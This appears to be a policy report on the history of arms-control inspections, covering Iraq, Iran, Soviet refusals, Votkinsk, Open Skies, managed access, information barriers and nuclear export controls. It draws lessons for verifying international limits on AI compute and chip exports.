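In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors under a new law. Slavin of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the law froze inspectors' access to declared sites, the installation of surveillance equipment and the sharing of data. Iran wanted guarantees of its security and of its right to enrich uranium before it would resume cooperation.

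In September Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo for restarting inspections, but Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions later that month and Iran largely withdrew its cooperation. Access then partly recovered, and Grossi said in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). By February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power plant under construction, Newsday reported, though Iran described normal inspections as "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

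The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In June, Grossi was confident that inspections would happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But in August, Eslami ruled out visits to the damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026).

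Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the three months to November 2026. For almost a year and a half, the agency has been unable to check a stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it should normally verify every month. If enriched further, the stockpile could provide material for up to 10 bombs. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began.

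Iran told the IAEA in November that talks about monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency's work stay confidential. Eslami said that Grossi had become "one of our enemies" and was passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)).

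Espionage is therefore only part of Iran's complaint. Even if the IAEA kept every secret, Iran would still have reason to fear an attack. Iran may also find it useful that nobody knows where its uranium is. Better confidentiality might remove one objection, but it probably wouldn't be enough to bring the inspectors back.

### Soviet refusals, 1946 to 1963

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international nuclear control to the UN. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the uranium mines, and its inspectors would search for secret nuclear activities. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

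The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons before discussing controls. Soviet officials attacked the Baruch Plan as interference in their internal affairs by an authority with a Western majority. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

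Here the complaint about inspection was mostly a pretext. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a rapid effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. Honest inspectors would have threatened this programme as much as spies would. Stalin also had little reason to let the United States keep its monopoly while everyone else submitted to checks.

But inspectors would have exposed other secrets. American military planners knew so little about Soviet territory that they relied partly on captured German aerial photographs to choose targets. A survey of Soviet mines and factories would have helped them greatly.

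At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. He presented this as a safeguard against surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him it was a bald espionage plot.

Khrushchev had a point, because equal terms would have benefited the United States more. A Soviet agent could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers and shop-bought maps, while the Soviet Union kept whole cities off its maps. The United States was also about to take the photographs without Soviet consent. Eisenhower had approved the U-2 in November 1954, and it first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. He later admitted that he had expected Moscow to refuse the proposal. It could have reduced the danger of war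 and still been partly propaganda. The idea returned in a very different form in the Open Skies Treaty of 1992.

The Soviet Union was hiding weakness as well as strength. Khrushchev boasted in the late 1950s about producing missiles in great numbers, but by 1961 he had only a handful that could reach the United States. He wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered the country's relative weakness, and that this might have encouraged an attack. The United States discovered it by satellite instead, and announced publicly in October 1961 that it was well ahead. Khrushchev wrote his memoirs after losing power and had a reputation to protect, but the small number of missiles supports his account of Soviet weakness.

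The Soviet Union did accept inspection in Antarctica, where it had no missiles or factories. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, it agreed to let other parties' observers visit any of its stations there at any time and fly over them. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see at home, and not only to inspection in principle.

### Three inspections or seven

Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958. Scientists from both sides initially agreed that a network of seismic stations could detect most underground explosions, but new American data showed that small explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year and had come down to seven by February 1963. In December 1962, Khrushchev had offered two or three a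 year, along with three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between three and seven visits. Suppose the instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 42% chance. Real inspectors would have concentrated on the most suspicious events. Seven visits would have been a useful improvement, but they would not have made detection certain.

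Going from three visits to seven would have made less difference to espionage. If each visit had covered 500 square kilometres, seven would have covered 3,500, or less than 0.02% of Soviet territory. A government that believed inspectors were a serious spying risk would hardly have accepted three visits but rejected seven. Moscow could also have reduced the risk through rules about routes, aircraft and escorts, but it refused to discuss these until the two sides had agreed on the number of visits.

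Khrushchev gave another explanation to the American editor Norman Cousins in April 1963. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections because he believed the Americans would agree to that number, and had looked foolish when they asked for more. American negotiators denied they had ever offered three. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators already thought seven inspections was too few.

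That summer Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections and again called inspection espionage. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which continued for decades.

The fear of spying was therefore probably strongest in 1955, when secrecy still protected Soviet targets and hid Soviet weakness. In 1946 it mattered less than the bomb programme. By 1963 satellites had already exposed much of what Khrushchev wanted to hide, and the argument over numbers had more to do with pride and domestic politics than with spying.

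### What makes abuse possible, and suspicion believable

| | Iraq, 1991–1998 | Iran, to late 2026 | Soviet Union, 1946–1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly the governments that lent them | The IAEA | Nobody, as no inspections took place; the proposals varied |
| Source of intelligence and equipment | Largely the United States and its allies | The IAEA, with tips from member states | The United States would have flown its own planes |
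| The rival's separate spying | Extensive | Extensive | Balloons, U-2s and later satellites |
| Misuse of inspections | Documented | No public evidence | None possible |

The United States could misuse the inspections in Iraq because it employed some of the inspectors, helped decide where they went, installed their equipment and analysed what they recorded. UNSCOM also had to keep its methods secret from Iraq, which was cheating. Iraqi engineers therefore couldn't examine the cameras' transmitters, and UNSCOM depended on the Americans who had built them.

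Cankaya and colleagues propose an optical splitter that gives the host a copy of what the inspector receives. It would have helped only a little in Baghdad, because it wouldn't have revealed a hidden antenna or a recorder that a technician emptied by hand. To rule those out, a host needs to open the equipment before installation and after every repair.

The IAEA avoids the worst of these arrangements because its inspectors work for the agency. Iran's accusation still sounds plausible to many people, partly because of what happened in Iraq and partly because governments that read the agency's reports have bombed the sites described in them. When a rival is already spying, the host often can't tell whether an attack relied on information from an inspector or from another source, and the agency can't easily prove that it leaked nothing.

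A host that is breaking the rules can exploit this uncertainty, as Iran may be doing. But a host that has cheated may still have a valid complaint. Iraq hid weapons programmes from UNSCOM and was right about the spying.

Export controls could create the same uncertainty about AI chip inspections. Suppose international inspectors visit a Chinese data centre in March, and in May the US Commerce Department blacklists the reseller that supplied its chips. American officials might have found the reseller through customs records, but the Chinese government was already suspicious of chip tracking in the H20 dispute and would probably blame the inspectors. If both sides had the same record of everything the inspectors received, they could at least check whether it included the reseller's name.

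## Design features that separated monitoring from advantage-seeking

American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, from July 1988 to December 2009, first under the 1987 INF Treaty and later under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They had no right to enter the plant, so they checked what came out of it. The Soviet government had called inspection espionage for decades, but it accepted these inspectors under rules that tightly limited what their instruments could reveal.

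### Measuring one thing

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which Votkinsk was still assembling. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, so inspectors had to find a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

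For this the United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. The two governments set its limits in the 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the difference between the missiles would span about 28 pixels. That was enough to tell them apart, but the image was too coarse to show fine detail.

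The inspectors also saw very little of the missile. The image showed only the top and bottom edges of the second stage, along its full length and a small margin at each end. They were not allowed to image a band 139 centimetres wide down the middle.

The Soviet hosts could enforce these limits themselves. They marked the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off, and could shield everything else. They placed radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the American inspectors had to erase the image in front of the hosts and start again. The inspectors could not switch on the machine without telling the hosts, who could measure its power with their own instruments.

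The agreement also let a host refuse any equipment that could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements". Inspectors on patrol carried radios that worked on a single agreed frequency, and the host could examine the radios at any time. Iraq had no such protection against UNSCOM's cameras.

Inspectors checked closed SS-25 canisters by measuring neutrons, which could distinguish the SS-25's single warhead from the SS-20's three. The two sides first took benchmark readings from both types of missile. A canister passed if all of an inspector's readings were within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. The hosts still had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice per inspection, in case someone had found a way to fool the detector.

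Despite these rules, CargoScan caused the treaty's worst dispute at Votkinsk. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, safety and storage of data on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that Soviet officials also worried about what design details the X-rays might reveal.

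On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the two sides agreed to hold it in a nearby building while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets lost patience, opened the canister for a visual check, as the treaty required, and sent the missile away without a scan, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Two more missiles left the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. They changed some procedures without weakening the scanner, and regular scanning began by the end of March.

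The dispute stayed small because the inspectors could also look inside the missile canister. Lifflander and his colleagues shone torches into the open canister and saw what appeared to be a three-stage SS-25, and Washington called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. The treaty allowed eight such openings a year to deter anyone from hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

However, narrow measurement took a long time to arrange. The inspectors arrived in July 1988 and worked for almost 21 months without CargoScan while the two sides negotiated over pixels and detectors. Narrow measurement also depended on a fixed, measurable difference between the banned missile and the permitted one. CargoScan would have been useless if Soviet engineers had been able to change the length of a stage as easily as a programmer changes code.

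### Equal exposure

While Americans watched Votkinsk, up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The first teams arrived at the two sites on the same day. The Magna plant had made motors for the Pershing II, a missile the treaty banned, until 1987. The United States offered it for inspection mainly so that both countries would have foreign inspectors at a factory gate.

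The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that, under START, the United States wanted to monitor Soviet mobile-missile factories continuously but had never deployed a mobile missile. The United States therefore classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and opened part of a production plant to Soviet inspectors.

The Americans probably learned more at Votkinsk, which was still assembling modern missiles, than the Soviets did in Utah. But a government that must accept the same rules at home has a good reason not to propose excessive ones, as the United States had found after earlier calling for almost unlimited inspections.

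START also required both countries to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Telemetry helps show how much weight a missile can lift and how many warheads it can release, both of which the treaty limited. The earlier SALT II agreement had banned encrypting telemetry only where doing so would impede verification, and it let the country conducting the test decide when that was the case. When Washington complained about Soviet encryption in the 1980s, a Soviet official asked which data the United States could not pick up. According to a press report in the CIA's archive, the United States refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits of its listening equipment.

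START avoided this problem by making each country hand over all the data it broadcast during missile tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing country had 50 days to supply tapes of each flight, the information needed to decode them, and a record of the missile's acceleration. The other side had the right to acquire a machine to play the tapes if it lacked one.

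Each country could still encrypt some data in up to two tests a year of one existing type of missile. The exception covered only the front section, which carries the warheads, after it had separated from the rest of the missile. This let the parties share the data they needed to count warheads while keeping some details of the warheads secret.

The telemetry exchange served intelligence as well as verification. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, advised during the negotiations that any new US position on telemetry "should enhance our collection capabilities" (NRO's *Telemetry Signal Parameters*). The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Special Topics* reports that Russia supplied playback machines, spare parts and training to the National Security Agency, the main American eavesdropping service, which analysed the Russian tapes. Moscow knew American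 intelligence would use the data and accepted this because it received American data in return.

By the time the United States and Russia negotiated New START, which they signed in 2010, Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was occasionally testing old ones. Russia complained that the earlier bargain now burdened it more. The two sides agreed to share data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each.

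Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need this telemetry to verify New START, which set no limit on the weight a missile could lift. Both countries kept the exchange to reassure each other. Reciprocity can therefore make side information tolerable without reducing it, but only while both sides consider the exchange fair. New START also ended the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

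### The same pictures for everyone

The Open Skies Treaty, which 24 countries signed in 1992, let its members photograph one another's whole territory from unarmed aircraft. It revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal but gave the country being photographed much stronger protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the sensors could reveal military forces, factories and railways but not sensitive details of electronic equipment.

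The Open Skies Treaty allowed photographs with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. Aircraft and sensors had to pass certification before use, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, and the technology had to be available to every member. The host country could inspect the equipment when the aircraft arrived and put its own officials on board. It also received 72 hours' notice, enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise, but could not declare any area off limits.

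The host received a copy of all the data from each flight, and other members could buy copies (NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*). This access was particularly valuable to countries without satellites. Members made more than 1,500 flights, including some along the Ukrainian–Russian border in 2014, at Ukraine's invitation. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

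Most disputes were about access. As Davis recounts in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres in 2014 and banned flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded in 2017 with restrictions, including a limit on flights over Hawaii. It announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and left that November.

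Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also accused Russia of misusing the pictures, saying that Moscow "appears to use" them to support a doctrine of striking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons (The Moscow Times, 2020). This is possible, since the treaty let Russia photograph airports, industrial plants and railways, which are all potential targets.

But the flights probably added little to what Russia could learn elsewhere. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, companies sold satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, sharper than the flights' 30-centimetre limit allowed. The Russian Foreign Ministry answered concerns about its new digital cameras by saying that the limit applied to them as well as to film. Some American military officials still thought the flights helped Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites,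 and Davis notes that aircraft can avoid some of the problems satellites have with cloud and fixed orbits.

The United States could tell from its own copies exactly what Russia had photographed, but it could not see what Russian planners did with theirs. The treaty allowed members to use the data only for the treaty's purposes, and it gave them no way to check whether others complied.

After the United States withdrew, it could still get pictures of Russia from its allies, who made up most of the remaining members, without accepting Russian flights over its own territory. Russia insisted that the remaining members not pass on data from flights over Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). President Joe Biden's administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left that December. Sharing data with every member had worked while both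 rivals belonged to the treaty, but it put Russia at a disadvantage once the United States had left.

The monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shares data even more widely. Its plan includes 321 stations worldwide that detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. The host country usually operates the station. The readings go to a data centre in Vienna with digital signatures that reveal tampering. Every state that has signed the treaty can get both the raw data and the centre's analysis.

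The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network shares its data with all member states, which makes it hard for any one government to control the evidence. A small country can ask its own seismologists to check an American accusation. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Its data reveal few military secrets because the stations record signals that have travelled far from their source. The data also have civilian uses, such as tsunami warnings.

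A host country can still switch off a monitoring station. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russia said sending it was voluntary because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had not entered into force. For the same reason, nobody can yet demand an on-site inspection, which might be the only way to identify a very small underground explosion.

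### Letting the host cover things up

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a much more intrusive check. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the host receives notice. The convention gives the host no right to refuse, although the executive council of the organisation that runs it can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote.

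In return, the host gets managed access, which lets it protect unrelated secrets while showing that it complies. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

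Suppose inspectors suspect that a factory makes nerve agent, and the host doesn't want them to see a secret process for making a medicine. The host could cover the control panels and let the inspectors take samples from the drains. The inspectors' instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample only with a library of relevant chemicals and does not report the rest. If no nerve agent or its by-products turn up, the inspectors have useful evidence and the process stays secret.

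British officials tested the idea during the negotiations by running practice inspections at their own military sites. The organisation's inspectors have held exercises since then. But no member has requested a real challenge inspection, despite several public accusations of cheating. A government that requests one may have to reveal some of its intelligence, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return.

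It is therefore unclear how managed access would work against a determined cheat. A host could use the covers to hide a violation, and inspectors would have to judge whether its alternative evidence was good enough. The United States has also weakened the promise of access. Its law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and a rival would want the same exception.

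### Showing only the answer

Covers don't help when the secret is the object the inspector has to check. Radiation from a nuclear warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed reading also gives clues about the warhead's design. Neither the United States nor Russia would give an inspector those clues, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other states build weapons.

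From 1996 to 2002, the two countries and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an information barrier, equipment that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed result. In one design, a sealed device checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount. The device showed a green light for yes or a red light for no, then discarded the readings.

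Russian engineers demonstrated a working version at the Sarov nuclear laboratory in 2009. The technical work had largely succeeded, but the Initiative had ended seven years earlier, political interest was gone, and neither government had placed any weapons material under the arrangement.

The host also has to be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the green light isn't rigged. If the inspector supplies the device, the host will want to keep it afterwards in case it has stored something secret. If the host supplies it, the inspector may suspect that it always shows green.

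Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to solve this by designing a device together. Since Norway has no nuclear weapons, Britain could not show Norwegian engineers a real one. So in a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power, Britain sent the inspectors, and a piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. The exercise showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could build such equipment together without sharing weapon secrets. It provided much less evidence about whether the equipment could detect that a state had put something else in the container.

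One way to make both sides trust a device is to make it very simple. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a radiation detector around a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The processor has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for people to examine under a microscope, and its designers could not have planned a hidden function for a warhead inspection decades later.

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had proposed a different approach in 2014, using the idea behind zero-knowledge proofs. Their method never records the secret, so the electronics cannot leak it. It compares a suspect warhead with one that both sides accept as real by firing neutrons through each and counting how many come out at different points.

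Before the test, the host secretly adds a starting count to each detector. If a real warhead would add 300 counts at one point, the host starts that detector at 700 so that the total comes to about 1,000. At another point the warhead might add 450, so the host starts that detector at 550. If the warhead is real, every detector ends near 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake that let through 400 neutrons at the first point would produce a count of 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32.

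A cheating host might prepare detectors with special starting counts to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the suspect one. A host that had prepared a special set would have a 50% chance of that set being used on the fake. After five rounds with new detectors, its chance of escaping detection every time would be about 3%.

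The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested it with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. The detectors showed when the pattern had been changed and gave a blank result when the patterns matched. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a related method that uses X-rays to distinguish isotopes, testing it on uranium instead of a real weapon. Both methods have therefore worked on simple stand-ins, but a real warhead is more complicated and its owner guards it much more closely.

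These comparisons also need a genuine warhead as a reference. Inspectors might choose one at random from a missile on active duty, because a state would be unlikely to rely on fake weapons for its defence. They would then have to keep it under seal, since a host that could swap it for a fake would pass every later test.

### Who employs the inspectors

After UNSCOM's work in Iraq had become a source of American intelligence, the Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, had previously run the IAEA. Governments had lent UNSCOM its inspectors and paid their salaries, but UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the UN controlled, funded the commission. It recruited from many countries and trained its own staff.

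Blix still wanted intelligence from governments, because inspectors cannot search a whole country at random. A government could give UNMOVIC a tip about a suspicious building, and UNMOVIC would decide whether to go there. But Blix insisted that UNMOVIC give governments nothing in exchange beyond its official reports to the Security Council.

UNMOVIC began inspections in November 2002 and, in less than four months, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and Blix complained that few of the tips he received led to anything. These results suggested that the intelligence was wrong. An inspectorate that depended on the governments that supplied that intelligence for its staff and analysis might have found it harder to say so.

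The reforms did not end the accusations. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too, though no evidence comparable to the UNSCOM revelations has emerged against them. The reforms also could not stop governments from spying separately. UNMOVIC's independence gave it no power over member states' actions, and it withdrew in March 2003, just before the United States and its allies invaded.

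UNMOVIC also gave up some expertise by hiring its own staff. Many of its recruits needed training, and they had almost three years to prepare before their first inspection. Inspectors might not have that much time under an agreement that had to begin quickly.

### Counterparts for compute

Most of these features have a counterpart among the proposals for checking AI agreements, but chips differ from missiles and chemicals in ways that matter:

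| Feature | Counterpart for compute | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measurement (Votkinsk scanner) | Coarse location checks; power readings for a whole site; a gateway that gives the inspector only hashes | A missile stage has a fixed length. Developers can change how training looks to a sensor, so the parties would have to keep revising the test. |
| Backup check (opening a canister) | A visit or a re-run of recorded work when a monitor fails or raises an alarm | An open canister shows which missile is inside. An open server rack doesn't show what the chips computed last week. |
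| Reciprocity (Votkinsk and Magna; telemetry) | Equal numbers of inspected data centres, with the same monitors in both countries | Equal numbers can expose very unequal secrets, and one country designs most of the leading chips. |
| Shared data (Open Skies) | An optical splitter that gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives | The host can safely have a copy, but sharing detailed records with every member could spread trade secrets. As with Open Skies, a copy doesn't show how a government uses the data. |
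| International network (nuclear test ban) | A joint centre that receives signed readings and gives every party the same analysis | Explosions send signals across borders. Training runs mostly don't, so the sensors have to be inside or next to the data centre. |
| Managed access (chemical weapons) | Covered screens, random choice of racks, and no access to unrelated customers' work | Nerve agent leaves traces in drains. A deleted training run may leave none, and the memory that the host wants to shield could contain the violation. |
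| Information barrier (warheads) | A sealed facility that re-runs samples and reports only pass or fail | A simple processor can compare results but can't re-run a large model, so the facility also needs fast chips that neither side trusts. |
| Accepted reference object (zero-knowledge test) | Recordings of permitted work that teach a monitor what is normal | Warheads of one type stay much the same for years. Permitted AI work changes every few months. |
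| Independent staff and one-way intelligence (UNMOVIC) | An inspectorate that hires its own engineers, accepts tips and releases only compliance findings | Much of the expertise is in a few companies. Inspectors who later join one could take a rival's training methods with them. |

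## Whether supply restrictions and verification can coexist

With AI chips, one rival would both decide whether to sell the chips to the other and inspect them. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles, but neither bought its missiles from the other. The closest precedents are regimes in which states restricted a technology and also checked how buyers used it, as they have in nuclear trade for more than 50 years.

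### Safeguards as a condition of supply

Article III.2 of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections that the IAEA uses to confirm that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

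The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so the main suppliers formed the Zangger Committee in 1971 to agree on a list. Selling anything on this "trigger list" requires safeguards. Soviet officials presented their own list in early 1973 and proposed additions to the committee's, according to NonProArchive's *Implementation of Article III of the non-proliferation treaty 1973* (2023). So the superpowers were working out common limits on nuclear sales while the United States was restricting computer sales to the Soviet Union.

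In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). According to the group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), the meetings also brought in suppliers outside the NPT. France was one of them. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, asking buyers for formal assurances and urging particular caution over technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium.

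A country outside the NPT could still accept inspectors at an imported reactor while running other reactors without inspections. In 1992 the NSG closed this gap for new sales by requiring "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities. It also began controlling dual-use industrial equipment, because Iraq had bought unlisted goods and used them to make items on the trigger list.

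The checks Washington wants on exported chips resemble the nuclear export arrangement before 1992, because they cover only what the supplier sells. Suppose a country has 200,000 imported chips and 400,000 equally powerful ones of its own. Checks on the imports would cover a third of its compute, and the country could do forbidden training on the rest. An agreement to limit training would need something closer to full-scope safeguards.

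In 2008 the NSG made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT. India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, it could import fuel and equipment for the safeguarded facilities. Supporters could cite the reactors that came under inspection, but critics objected that India had won the benefits of the treaty without giving up its weapons, and that imported uranium would leave more of its own for bombs.

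The exception also made the rule look negotiable for a large enough customer. India and Pakistan have since applied to join the group, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that members have refused both because they are outside the NPT.

A similar bargain for AI might let a country buy chips for inspected civilian data centres and keep inspectors out of its military ones. This would protect military secrets, but it would be a poor way to verify a limit on training if the military sites were big enough for a forbidden run.

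### What suppliers learn from the inspections

The NSG has no inspectors. Each member government decides on its own export licences, and the IAEA carries out the inspections. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a host can reject individual inspectors. It can also keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them. The agreement forbids the agency from passing what it learns to other states, apart from specific information that its Board of Governors needs.

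Before approving a sale, a supplier needs very little of this information, only whether the buyer has a safeguards agreement in force and whether the agency has found a breach. Suppliers give the agency more detail than they need from it. Governments that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of safeguards from 1997, tell the agency what listed equipment they have exported, which helps inspectors notice when a buyer has failed to declare that equipment.

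The separation isn't complete. Some governments on the Board are suppliers, and Iran's grievances against the agency include the circulation of inspection reports among member states. Findings can also lead to denial of supply, because in 2005 the NSG adopted a procedure for suspending nuclear sales to countries that break their safeguards agreements. But a buyer knows about this penalty in advance and can avoid it by complying, whereas a host whose chips' serial numbers reach export-control investigators might lose the chips even if it has followed the agreement.

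Chip sales could depend on a similarly short message. An international inspectorate could certify that a country was complying, and BIS could approve exports on that basis without receiving customer lists or power readings. BIS would still investigate smuggling with its own sources, so it would not decide every licence on the certificate alone.

### The promise of peaceful access

States without nuclear weapons expected something in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Article IV of the NPT recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers then met in private and added conditions that were not in the treaty. The NSG acknowledges concerns that it has tried to deprive states of nuclear technology and has imposed requirements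 on countries that had no part in setting them.

The group answers that it has refused listed goods to only a few NPT members, and that almost all refusals have involved countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. It also points out that the guidelines apply to trade among its own members, most of which import much of their nuclear technology and must give the same assurances as any other buyer. Since 1996 it has worked to be more open through seminars, a website and public explanations of its decisions.

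This defence is reasonable for ordinary reactor sales but weaker for enrichment technology, which suppliers may withhold even from a buyer that accepts every inspection. Under a principle the NSG adopted in 1994, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has joined. The count of refusals also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

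India had a more specific complaint. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur power plant for 30 years. A 1978 American law made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, even to existing customers, and the United States stopped the shipments, although India had kept the plant itself under safeguards throughout. France took over as supplier in the early 1980s. A country that buys AI chips under renewable licences would have reason to worry about a similar change, and it might not find another supplier.

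### The Australia Group and the chemical treaty

The same argument arose over chemicals. In the 1980s a UN investigation found that Iraq had obtained ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons from several Western countries. Fifteen governments began coordinating their export controls in 1985 as the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Members tell one another in confidence which export licences they have refused, and promise not to approve a sale that another member has denied.

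The Chemical Weapons Convention came later and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article XI bars members from maintaining trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) recounts that non-aligned states argued that Article XI made the group's barriers to chemical trade inadmissible. The group's members replied that their controls were consistent with the convention and essential to stopping the spread of chemical weapons.

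Neither side gave way, but the convention took effect and the inspections went ahead. Joining also brought a trade benefit, because the convention bans members from selling some of the most sensitive chemicals to non-members. The Australia Group of supplier countries and the OPCW inspectorate have separate staff and jobs. The group publicly supports the OPCW's work, but its members keep "sovereign control" over licensing, according to its June 2026 statement.

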